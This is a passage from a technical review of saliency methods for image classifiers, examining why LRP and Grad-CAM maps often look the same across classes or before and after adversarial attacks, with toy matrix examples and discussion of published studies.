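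The measurements indicate that when an attack changes the prediction, the Grad-CAM map for the original class usually still highlights the object. They don't support the general claim that Grad-CAM maps stay the same. When the map is computed for the newly predicted class instead, a strong attack targeting a random class clearly changes the CAM map. The evidence for insensitivity in that setting comes mostly from visual inspection and from scores that ignore movement within the object. All of the classifiers were convolutional, so the results may not apply to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another.

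There is much less evidence about LRP. None of the papers that scored the change in a map included it, and Zhang and colleagues mention it only as a method their attack on gradient maps could extend to. The argument that LRP maps fail to reflect a changed prediction has to rest on the general statement by Gu and Tresp and on the arithmetic of the propagation rules.

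## Why relevance propagation can give the same map for every class

An LRP map should depend on the class it explains, but Gu and colleagues found in 2018 that maps of the same image were almost identical across classes. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, three convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each image, they drew one map for each of the network's three highest-scoring classes and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred, where scores were still positive.

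This result alone is ambiguous because most ImageNet photographs show a single object, and three breeds of dog may well share their evidence. Photographs with both a zebra and an elephant make a better test, because a map for "zebra" should not highlight the elephant. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were nearly the same, and each highlighted both animals. Gu and colleagues saw the same thing inside the network when they drew maps for eight neurons in the first fully connected layer. They used an image that VGG-16 labelled "toyshop", and the eight maps were almost identical. Gu's doctoral thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), repeats the VGG-16 result.

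Gu and colleagues attribute this to the forward pass, which determines which neurons can receive relevance. LRP gives no relevance to neurons that the ReLU set to zero or that max pooling did not select. Which neurons these are depends on the image and not on the class being explained, so the same neurons and pixels receive relevance for every class. The amounts can differ, but Gu and colleagues expected only slight differences.

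They also considered whether the Taylor expansion behind the z-plus rule might lose class information by stopping at first order. They showed that including the higher-order terms gives the same rule under the derivation's own assumptions.

The claim that the amounts hardly differ is the weak point in this explanation. The ordinary gradient passes through the same ReLUs and pooling choices, so if these determined the map, gradient maps for different classes should look alike too. Sixt and colleagues found that they don't, so they reject the explanation and trace the similarity to the z-plus rule itself.

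### Products of non-negative matrices

For each layer, the shares that the z-plus rule computes form a matrix, with one column for each upper neuron and one row for each lower neuron. No entry is negative, and conservation makes each column add up to 1. Moving relevance down a layer means multiplying by this matrix, so the whole map is a product:

$$R^{(1)} = S_1 S_2 \cdots S_n\, v_c$$

Here $S_1$ is the matrix for the layer nearest the pixels, $S_n$ is the matrix for the last layer, and $v_c$ is a list with the logit of class $c$ in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The pixel layer needs a variant of the rule, but Sixt and colleagues note that this variant was also designed to give non-negative outputs. Changing the explained class changes only $v_c$, the last factor in the product.

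Take a network with two neurons in every layer and the same matrix throughout:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the relevance for class A starts on the first neuron, and all the relevance for class B starts on the second. The table shows how each is distributed in the layers below. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of relevance values have the same pattern and differ at most in strength.

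| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the two neurons to a fifth of its previous size. After three layers, the difference between the classes is too small to see. Unequal logits would only scale the two results differently, and normalisation removes that difference.

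Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of limited size, with no column made up entirely of zeros, whose entries settle towards a limit. If the limit also has no zero column and no two columns at right angles to each other, then the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar{c}\,\gamma^{T}$$

In a rank-one matrix $\bar{c}\gamma^{T}$, every column is a multiple of one column, $\bar{c}$. Multiplying the matrix by any vector $v$ gives $\bar{c}\,(\gamma^{T}v)$, which is $\bar{c}$ times a single number. The layers above, including the last one, which decides the prediction, can therefore change the map's strength or sign but not its pattern.

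The theorem is easier to picture if the columns are drawn as arrows from a common origin. Arrows with no negative entries all point into the same quadrant and form a cone. When the product is multiplied by another non-negative matrix, each new column is a non-negative combination of the old ones, so it lies inside the existing cone. The cone therefore never widens, and in general it narrows at each step until only one direction is left. The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns. That angle can stop shrinking before it reaches zero only if the later matrices stop mixing the columns, which happens only in the cases the theorem excludes.

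Those exclusions matter in convolutional networks. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they have no non-zero entry in common, meaning that the two neurons use entirely different inputs. This is normal for neurons that cover distant parts of an image. Relevance from different channels at one location therefore converges quickly, but relevance from different locations converges only once the filters overlap. This never happens with 1 by 1 filters, which cover a single position. On ResNet-50's final 7 by 7 grid, a few successive 3 by 3 filters are enough to reach most positions.

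The theorem describes an infinite product of matrices, so it doesn't show how quickly the columns converge in a network like VGG-16, which has 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues estimated the speed by multiplying random matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution as a 1 by 1 filter. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product approached each other exponentially fast. After seven multiplications the columns were identical to within machine precision, even when half of the matrix entries were zero.

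### What trained networks do

Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They used 200 images and tested LRP along with several other methods that alter the backward pass. In one example, they computed z-plus maps for the same picture with VGG-16, first for the class "Persian cat" and then for "King Charles spaniel". After normalisation, the reported L1 distance between the two maps was 0.000371.

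For the full set, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods whose matrix products converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. These measurements, made on ordinary networks with their trained weights in place, support Gu and colleagues' observation.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a further test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down, and redraws the map after each step. Random weights change the network's output, so a map that explains the output should change too. According to Sixt and colleagues, Adebayo's team reported a failure only for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. Sixt and colleagues found that the z-plus rule and several others also failed.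 Some of these maps kept an SSIM close to 1 with the original even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

In another test, they randomised the relevance instead of the weights. They placed two lists of random numbers at an upper layer of an intact network, propagated both down using the method's rule, and measured the cosine similarity between them at each layer below. Five lists for each of the 200 images gave 1,000 such paths. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and the proportional LRP rule. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median similarity for the z-plus rule was within a millionth of 1.

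In convolutional layers, however, Sixt and colleagues computed this similarity separately at each location. A value of 0.99 means that the relevance at a location has nearly the same mix of channels regardless of the relevance passed down from the layers above. The amount of relevance at each location could still depend on the class, so the map could be brighter on the zebra for one class and on the elephant for the other. The comparison of the correct class with a random class rules this out for the z-plus rule, since SSIM covers the whole map.

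### Rules that keep classes apart

The proportional rule, which Sixt and colleagues call LRP-z, keeps negative contributions. In a network built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, it gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. To see why, leave out the biases and suppose that an active upper neuron $j$ has relevance $x_j g_j$, where $x_j$ is its activation and $g_j$ is the gradient of the explained logit with respect to it. A lower neuron $i$ then receives

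$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}x_i}{x_j}\, x_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = x_i g_i$$

The activation $x_j$ cancels, leaving the ordinary chain rule for gradients. The same cancellation happens at every layer down to the pixels. The gradient doesn't converge to a single direction, so LRP-z doesn't either.

Negative entries make the difference. Replace the matrix in the two-neuron example with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

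The matrix's columns still add up to 1, so it conserves relevance. After three layers, the relevance is (4.5, −3.5) for class A and (−3.5, 4.5) for class B. The two maps now differ more, but their large positive and negative values nearly cancel, which also makes such maps noisy.

Having some negative entries is not enough to prevent convergence. The $\alpha$-$\beta$ rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a common choice, subtracts negative contributions and still converged. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. Sixt and colleagues got clearer evidence from DeepLIFT, a related method that compares an image with a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. DeepLIFT did not converge, but it did when they changed it to propagate positive and negative relevance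 separately.

Composite rules only partly solve this problem. They use the proportional rule in the fully connected layers at the top and an $\alpha$-$\beta$ rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, this made the maps change when the weights were randomized, but mainly by getting brighter or dimmer over whole areas. The fine detail did not change, because convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutional layers. Such maps might distinguish a zebra from an elephant on the other side of the picture, but not a beak from an eye. On ResNet-50, the composite rule did not solve the problem, because the network averages each final feature map to one number and the backward pass therefore gives every location the same starting values. Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed as a remedy, subtracts one map from another but does not prevent the convergence.

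### A rival account

Zheng, Sang and Xu, in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a different reason for the same behaviour. They argue that methods such as z-plus LRP and Guided Backpropagation filter out negative terms in a way that aligns the map with the input image. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, many neurons, and random weights that favour no direction, the map is approximately the input image. In deeper networks, each aligned layer helps to align the next. Random weights don't disturb this process, so the map stays much the same when the weights are randomised.

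Their account covers Guided Backpropagation, which isn't a product of non-negative matrices. To compare it with the rank-one account, they deleted weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in linear layers and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. They found that the maps lost much of their content, and concluded that the methods do respond to some changes in the top layers.

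This limits where the rank-one theorem applies more than it refutes the theorem. A layer without most of its weights is likely to have zero columns and orthogonal columns, which the theorem excludes. Another of their experiments fits both accounts. They began the backward pass from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, or only the smallest tenth of the non-zero ones. When they started high in the network, the maps came out the same, as they would if the matrix product were close to rank one.

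### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defended methods that score badly when researchers randomise a network's weights.

Their first objection is to the score, SSIM, which contains the covariance between two maps. That covariance is zero on average if the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that produced only noise would get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which may explain part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights.

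Binder and colleagues also argue that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, the layers above can't either, so a good map should leave the water dark in both cases. They showed this with VGG-16 by keeping the lower layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and did not highlight the surface of a lake. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past some layers unchanged. After they randomised single layers, the 1,000 logits correlated strongly with their old values, so a nearly unchanged map fairly reflected how little the network had changed.

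A theorem extends the argument to networks without skip connections. Suppose a neuron has two groups of inputs of equal size, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. If the weights are random and normally distributed, then by the theorem's formula, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. Strongly active regions therefore tend to dominate the output before and after randomisation, and the maps as well.

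Finally, Binder and colleagues tested the maps on three trained networks by occlusion. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the network's score fell. Several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation found more influential regions than the gradient methods did. In an earlier test by Gu and colleagues on VGG-16, LRP did better than random patches but only about as well as the plain gradient. Covering a 9 by 9 patch at the brightest point of the map lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.37 for LRP and 0.38 for the gradient, compared with 0.08 for a random patch.

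In their reply, Binder and colleagues argue convincingly against ranking methods by their SSIM after randomisation. They accept such a test to check whether the weights affect the map at all, but not to judge which method is better. Their reply also weakens one part of Sixt and colleagues' case, since some similarity is expected after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why an intact VGG-16, with no randomized weights, produces the same z-plus map for a cat and a dog. Noise may account for some of the low similarity that other methods showed between classes, but it can't raise the z-plus rule's similarity to 1. Binder and colleagues also don't dispute the theorem or the measurements with random relevance in their main argument, so both stand. Much of their evidence comes from composite or adjusted rules, which partly avoid convergence.

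Success in the occlusion test also doesn't show that a map depends on the class. If an image contains one object, a map that marks the object's most prominent parts will do well whichever class it was computed for. Hiding the zebra's stripes lowers the score for "zebra" even if LRP would have produced the same map for "African elephant". LRP can therefore be good at finding pixels that affect the network's output but poor at showing which class's score they affect.

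Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer another explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to random weights. They derive limits on the values in a map and find that under the $\alpha$-$\beta$ rule these limits don't depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the limits for gradients do. However, we can infer little about the pattern of the values from a limit on their size, and most comparisons remove differences in size by normalising the maps.

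### Vision transformers

The studies above used convolutional networks. Transformers need additional rules for operations that the original rules don't cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) names normalisation layers and the products in which a transformer uses computed attention weights to mix information from different parts of its input. As *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains, AttnLRP splits the relevance of such a product equally between the attention weights and the values they mix, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules that also assign relevance to the position of each part of the input.

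The rank-one theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers. Many transformer versions of relevance propagation use the $\gamma$ rule, which gives positive weights extra influence but keeps negative ones. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan note that this rule approaches the z-plus rule only as $\gamma$ grows without limit, and typical settings are far from that. Skip connections also slow convergence. If half of the relevance in the two-neuron example bypassed each layer, three layers would give (0.608, 0.392) and (0.392, 0.608), so the classes would still be easy to tell apart. With more layers the maps would still converge, as they did in ResNet-50 despite its skip connections.

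The experimental results are mixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested the $\alpha$-$\beta$ rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. After full randomisation of the weights, the maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. The relevance took quite different routes through the network but still ended up in a similar pattern. On VGG-16, the proportional rule with a small stabilising constant kept a correlation of 0.341. That rule is close to gradient times input, so some of the surviving structure may come from multiplying by the image. Correlations of this size therefore don't demonstrate convergence to rank one.

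*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) combines CP-LRP with the $\gamma$ rule at $\gamma = 0.25$ and extends them to transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. The authors report that their maps pass the randomisation check. They also apply the method to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For pictures of a koala, a panda and an owl, the maps put more positive relevance on the animal for the correct caption than for "a photo of a car". This is encouraging, but they present it as an illustration, not a measurement.

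Chefer, Gur and Wolf instead combine relevance with the gradients of the attention weights. The gradient of the explained class then enters at every block, so the method doesn't depend on class information being preserved all the way down from the output. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes the resulting maps as class-specific.

Neither *Playing the Network Backward* nor *HiLRP* includes, among its main results, a similarity score for maps of two classes on the same image, the test that exposed the z-plus rule. Their main tests mostly measure whether a map lands on the object, which can happen even when relevance is propagated incorrectly. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the transformer Swin-B without suitable rules for all its layers. The total relevance was about three times the logit it should have equaled, but the brightest pixel still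 fell on the object in 98% of images. Whether a transformer version of LRP is class-discriminative probably depends on its rule, and these results don't settle the question for any version.

### From two classes to two images

Gu et al. and Sixt et al. compared maps for different classes on the same image, without attacking it. We can only infer from their results that a z-plus map will also stay the same after an attack.

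An attack changes both the image and the predicted class, but the theorem deals only with the change of class. On the attacked image, the z-plus maps for the old and new predictions should nearly coincide, just as they do on a clean image. However, the attacked image has its own common pattern $\bar{c}$, because the matrices in the product contain shares that LRP computes from the activations, and the attack changes those activations.

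In the two-neuron example, suppose an attack alters only the layer nearest the pixels and turns its matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.7 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map for class A becomes (0.204, 0.796) and the map for class B becomes (0.196, 0.804). The two maps still look the same, but both are now far from their earlier even split. A map can therefore change under attack even if it barely depends on the class.

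The map can stay the same only if the positive shares in the early layers barely change and the attack's effect builds up mainly in the later layers. This is plausible for attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount. In VGG-16, a neuron in the first layer adds up only 27 numbers, so a small change to each can't move the sum far, but the effects can accumulate over many layers. Renkhoff and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM maps deviated more in deeper layers is consistent with this, although those maps mix activations with gradients. Under the alignment account, the map should also hardly change if it largely reproduces the image's edges and the attack leaves them intact.

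The assumption is much weaker for an adversarial patch, which replaces a block of pixels and so changes the early activations under it. It can also fail for small perturbations. The shares are ratios, so where a neuron's positive input is close to zero, a slight change can redistribute them completely. One could test the assumption by drawing z-plus maps for the old and new classes on both the clean and the attacked image, and measuring how much the activations changed at each layer.

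## How a Grad-CAM map can stay the same while the winning class changes

A Grad-CAM map can stay the same when the winning class changes mainly because it explains one class's logit, while the prediction depends on which logit is largest. The rank-one convergence that makes z-plus maps so alike can't explain the unchanged map, because Grad-CAM computes the ordinary gradient only back to a late layer. Sixt and colleagues therefore count Grad-CAM among the methods that don't converge, though they warn that such methods "might still suffer from other limitations".

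### Evidence that two classes share

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) demonstrates the gap between a logit's map and the prediction with a linear classifier, in which an input feature $x_i$ contributes $w_i^t x_i$ to the logit of class $t$. If $x_i$ is positive, adding the same positive amount $\delta$ to its weight for every class raises every logit by $\delta x_i$. The differences between logits, the probabilities and the prediction don't change, but the feature contributes more to each logit, so a map of any one logit will show it as more important. A feature can therefore dominate the map of every class without affecting which class wins.

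A grid of four cells is enough to show the same effect in Grad-CAM. Take a classifier that averages each feature map and adds the averages to get its logits. It has three feature maps, also called channels:

- A shared channel, with 8 at the top left, counts towards both "cat" and "dog".
- A cat channel, with 2 at the top right, counts only towards "cat".
- A dog channel, with 1 at the bottom right, counts only towards "dog".

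All other cells are zero, and every channel that contributes to a class has a weight of 1. The logit for "cat" is (8 + 2)/4 = 2.5 and the logit for "dog" is (8 + 1)/4 = 2.25, so the network predicts "cat". An edit to the image then lowers the cat channel to 1 and raises the dog channel to 2. The two logits swap values, so the network now predicts "dog".

Because of the averaging, Grad-CAM gives each channel that a class uses a weight of 1/4. The "cat" map before the edit, read from top left to bottom right, is (2, 0.5, 0, 0). These values add up to 2.5, so the map accounts for the whole "cat" logit. The table shows the normalised maps, along with a map made by applying Grad-CAM to the winning class's logit minus the losing class's.

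| | Logits (cat, dog) | Grad-CAM map for the predicted class | Map of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the edit** | 2.5, 2.25 | (1, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| **After the edit** | 2.25, 2.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the top left cell counts as bright in either Grad-CAM map, so the maps' intersection over union is 1. The map of the difference moves entirely from the top right to the bottom right, because the shared channel cancels in the subtraction.

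Wang and Wang's point also applies here. If the shared channel had a weight of 10 for both classes, the logits before the edit would be 20.5 and 20.25. The lead would still be 0.25, but the Grad-CAM maps would be (1, 0.025, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0.025), which look identical.

Whether the map stays the same depends on how narrowly the new class wins. If the edit had raised the dog channel to 16, "dog" would have won by 6 to 2.25 and its map would have been (0.5, 0, 0, 1), with the brightest cell in a new place. This fits the comparisons of clean and attacked images, where the maps changed most clearly after attacks that raised the probability of an unrelated class to about 1.

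### Shared evidence in real photographs

The best documented cases involve bird species. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Jianyang Gu and colleagues (2025) examined a picture of a blue grosbeak, which differs from the grandala, another blue bird, mainly in wing colour. The picture's class activation maps for the two species were nearly identical and covered mostly the body, because the blue body raises both logits. Zhang, Gu and colleagues traced this to the classifier's final weights, which were similar for the two species. Most pairs of classes had dissimilar weights, however, so shared evidence should matter much less when an attack changes the prediction from boxer dog to airliner.

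Wang and Wang describe a network that mislabelled a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, giving the fulmar a probability of 0.731 and the albatross 0.221. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. They then blurred the areas with negative values in the albatross map, which should have raised the albatross's probability. Instead, it fell below 0.05, because the bird's remaining features supported the fulmar even more.

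Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this kind of test with a VGG-16 network on many bird photographs, using only images with a runner-up class that was also fairly probable. They found that the Grad-CAM maps for the two leading classes differed mostly in intensity. On the original images, the runner-up's average share of the two classes' combined probability was 0.288. It rose to 0.461 when they blurred everything except the areas that Grad-CAM marked as supporting the runner-up, and to 0.402 when they blurred everything except the areas marked as counting against it. Blurring may push any two classes towards equal shares, which would account for part of both increases, but a map that separated the runner-up's evidence from the winner's should still have produced a larger gap between the two results.

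In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how far the brightest 5% of pixels overlap in the maps for a network's first and second choices on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, a lenient standard, since two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. Grad-CAM failed this test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. On the first two, the p-value was 1, which in a one-sided test indicates that the overlap was mostly above 50%.

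DenseNet-201 passed when Williamson and colleagues computed the map from its last convolutional layer, but failed when they used the normalisation layer just before the final pooling. The convolutional layer supplies only a small fraction of the channels that reach the classifier, so its map leaves out most of the evidence. I would therefore give more weight to the failure.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that many methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes, which is a stronger claim than an overlap of more than half. A network's top two classes are also often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the evidence for both really is in the same part of the image.

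Grad-CAM does better when the evidence for two classes is in different places. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 people maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. People chose correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone. The improvement must come from Grad-CAM, although 61% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a network answered questions about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red base and the map for "yellow" its yellow cap.

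### Normalisation

Normalisation discards a map's overall strength, so it can hide a change in the explained logit. Gu and Tresp measured how much information this step can remove, but for Guided Backpropagation rather than Grad-CAM. On photographs with several labelled objects, the maps for two classes had zeros in almost exactly the same places, but before normalisation their average values differed by up to 80% of the larger average.

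The two maps in the four-cell example match even without normalisation. Both peak at 2 before rescaling, so showing the raw values would not have revealed the changed prediction.

### Removal of negative values

Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so it doesn't show evidence against the explained class. An attack can raise that class's score by removing this evidence, and the map can stay the same. Suppose the cat channel has a weight of −1 for "dog", so signs of a cat count against "dog". Before the edit, the "dog" logit is (8 − 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75, below the 2.5 for "cat". If an edit erases the cat channel and changes nothing else, "dog" rises to 2.25, "cat" falls to 2, and "dog" wins. The "dog" map is (1, 0, 0, 0.125) before and after the edit, because the only cell that changed went from negative to zero, and Grad-CAM shows both as zero.

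Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from the map because this helps Grad-CAM locate objects. Without this step, the share of ImageNet images on which it failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, removing negative values also discards information about the competition between classes.

A viewer also cannot recover that information by subtracting one finished map from another. Zhang and colleagues note in the Finer-CAM paper that the result differs from a map of the logit difference, because Grad-CAM has already removed the negative values from each map.

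### Averaged gradients

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can highlight places the network did not use. A single weight can strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature map as a whole, but it can't change the relative importance of places within it. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

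$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells, so it can miss a changed prediction in a network whose last layer has a separate weight for each cell. Suppose the network has one 2×2 feature map with the values (4, 3, 0, 0). The "cat" logit is the top-left value and the "dog" logit is the top-right value, so "cat" wins by 4 to 3. An edit swaps the two values, and "dog" wins. The average gradient is 1/4 for both classes, so Grad-CAM produces the same map for "cat" and "dog", which is (1, 0.75, 0, 0) before the edit and (0.75, 1, 0, 0) after it. At a threshold of 0.5, the same two cells are highlighted both times. HiResCAM, scaled to a maximum of 1, gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for "cat" before the edit and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" after it.

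Unlike in the shared-channel example, Grad-CAM here fails to explain even a single logit correctly. The "cat" map highlights the top right, which contributes nothing to the "cat" score.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM avoids this error when a network has one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The gradients are then that layer's weights, and each product in the formula is one of the terms the network adds up to compute the logit. They also compared the methods on two networks they had adapted to meet this condition. On one of them, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the terms of the logit ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane". The distance for HiResCAM was zero, as the proof guarantees. In examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

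The criticism doesn't apply to every classifier. Draelos and Carin also show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps, up to a constant factor, in networks that average each feature map before a single final layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet, DenseNets and the shared-channel example all have this design, so averaged gradients can't explain an unchanged map in them. Averaging may contribute to an unchanged map in VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues and Gu and Tresp attacked, but VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover it. HiResCAM also still explains one logit, so it would highlight shared evidence just as Grad-CAM does.

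### Coarse late layers

A Grad-CAM map of the difference between logits can't show evidence shifting within one cell of the grid. If the two right-hand cells in the shared-channel example were a single cell, even this map would highlight the same cell before and after the edit.

Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that low resolution is also why Grad-CAM missed some bicycles, whose frames are too thin for a 14 by 14 grid. A neuron in a late layer responds to a region of the image much larger than its cell, so an attack can change a cell's value by altering pixels well outside the block that the cell covers on the enlarged map.

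### The case that the map ignores the full decision

The main objection to class activation maps in *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) is that a map of one logit covers only part of the network's reasoning, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The paper argues that such a map can miss a manipulation that raises a competing logit. Its main concern is networks deliberately trained to produce misleading maps, but the argument applies equally to edited images.

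They wrongly conclude that the gradient of the true class's logit equals the negative sum of the gradients of all the other logits, on the grounds that softmax outputs add up to one. That relation holds for probabilities, not for logits. In the four-cell example, increasing the shared channel raises both logits, so their gradients have the same sign. The argument doesn't need this step, because it is enough that softmax depends on the differences between logits.

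The gradient of a probability shows what a single logit leaves out:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all classes $m$ and subtracts whatever raises the logits in general. For the shared channel in the example, both logits have the same gradient, so the bracket is zero and the channel contributes nothing. Wang and Wang complain that researchers and popular software often fail to distinguish explaining a logit from explaining a probability. Models in PyTorch, a widely used software library, usually leave out the softmax, so people often apply methods designed for probabilities to logits.

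A method that includes the other classes but weights them equally can still miss a change in the winning class. With 1,000 classes, the average of the other classes has little in common with the runner-up, and the version of DiffGradCAM that subtracts this average produces almost the same maps as Grad-CAM on normally trained networks.

### Whether the fault lies in the map or in how people read it

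A defender of Grad-CAM can reply that a map of the "dog" logit is meant to show what supports "dog", not why "dog" beat "cat". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) also distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?", and treats Grad-CAM as a method for answering the first question.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to study attacks meant to make a model predict a chosen class. When an attack fails, the paper describes the map as showing regions that support the target class's logit, though too weakly for that class to win. It also warns that the map doesn't establish what caused the output.

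The defence works for the shared-channel example, where the Grad-CAM map adds up exactly to the logit. The map is faithful by that standard, so it isn't a defect that it stays the same. But the defence fails when averaged gradients highlight a cell that the logit doesn't depend on. It is also incomplete when normalisation or the removal of negative values hides a real change in the explained logit, because the map then leaves out part of the answer even to the narrower question.

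The wider interpretation comes partly from the original paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a source of visual explanations for a network's decisions and used it to examine why VGG-16 misclassified images. Wang and Wang argue, citing work on how people explain things, that someone who asks why an image belongs to one class usually also wants to know why it doesn't belong to another. Even a fully accurate map of one logit can't show why the image doesn't belong to the other class.

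If a Grad-CAM map stays the same because the old and new classes share evidence, a map of the difference between the two classes' logits should still change under the attack. If that map also stays the same, the evidence may have shifted within a single cell, or averaging the gradients may have hidden the shift. The comparisons of clean and attacked images did not include this test for Grad-CAM. In the closest result, Gu and Tresp subtracted one class's Guided Backpropagation map from another's. For a picture of a sheepdog, the resulting map highlighted the head before the attack, and the background and parts of the body afterwards.

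## Tests in which the cause of the prediction is known

Comparing maps before and after an attack can show that a map stayed the same, but not that it should have changed, because nobody knows for certain which pixels the network relied on. Editing a single region of the image removes most of that uncertainty. If the prediction changes when only that region is edited, the edit must have caused the change, and a faithful map for the new prediction should highlight the region.

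This reasoning can fail because an edit can change the prediction while adding little to the new class's score. Suppose a photograph of a flower has a logit of 8 for "flower" and 7.9 for "spider", and an edit to one petal raises "spider" to 8.1. The edit alone changed the prediction, but it added only 0.2 to the "spider" logit, so an accurate map of that logit could be bright mostly outside the petal. If the edit had raised "spider" from 1 to 15, an accurate map should be brightest on the petal. The test is therefore fair when the new class has a low score before the edit and a much higher one afterwards.

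### Adversarial patches

In the best-known test of this kind, Subramanya and colleagues pasted a 64-by-64-pixel adversarial patch, covering 8.2% of the image, in the top-left corner, where it seldom overlaps the main object. For each image they chose the target class at random from the 999 wrong ones, so the photograph usually contained little evidence for that class. They drew the Grad-CAM map for the target class and measured how much of the map's total value, or heat, lay inside the patch. A uniform map would have 8.2% of its heat there.

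On 50,000 ImageNet images and VGG19-BN, a version of VGG-19 with normalisation layers, an ordinary square patch in the corner of the image forced the target class 99.98% of the time, and 76.26% of the heat in the Grad-CAM map fell on the patch. In this setting the map changed with the prediction, and anyone looking at it would have seen that the patch was responsible.

Subramanya and colleagues then turned the patch into a dual attack by minimising

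$$\ell(\tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{ij} \hat{G}^{t}_{ij}(\tilde{x})\, m_{ij}$$

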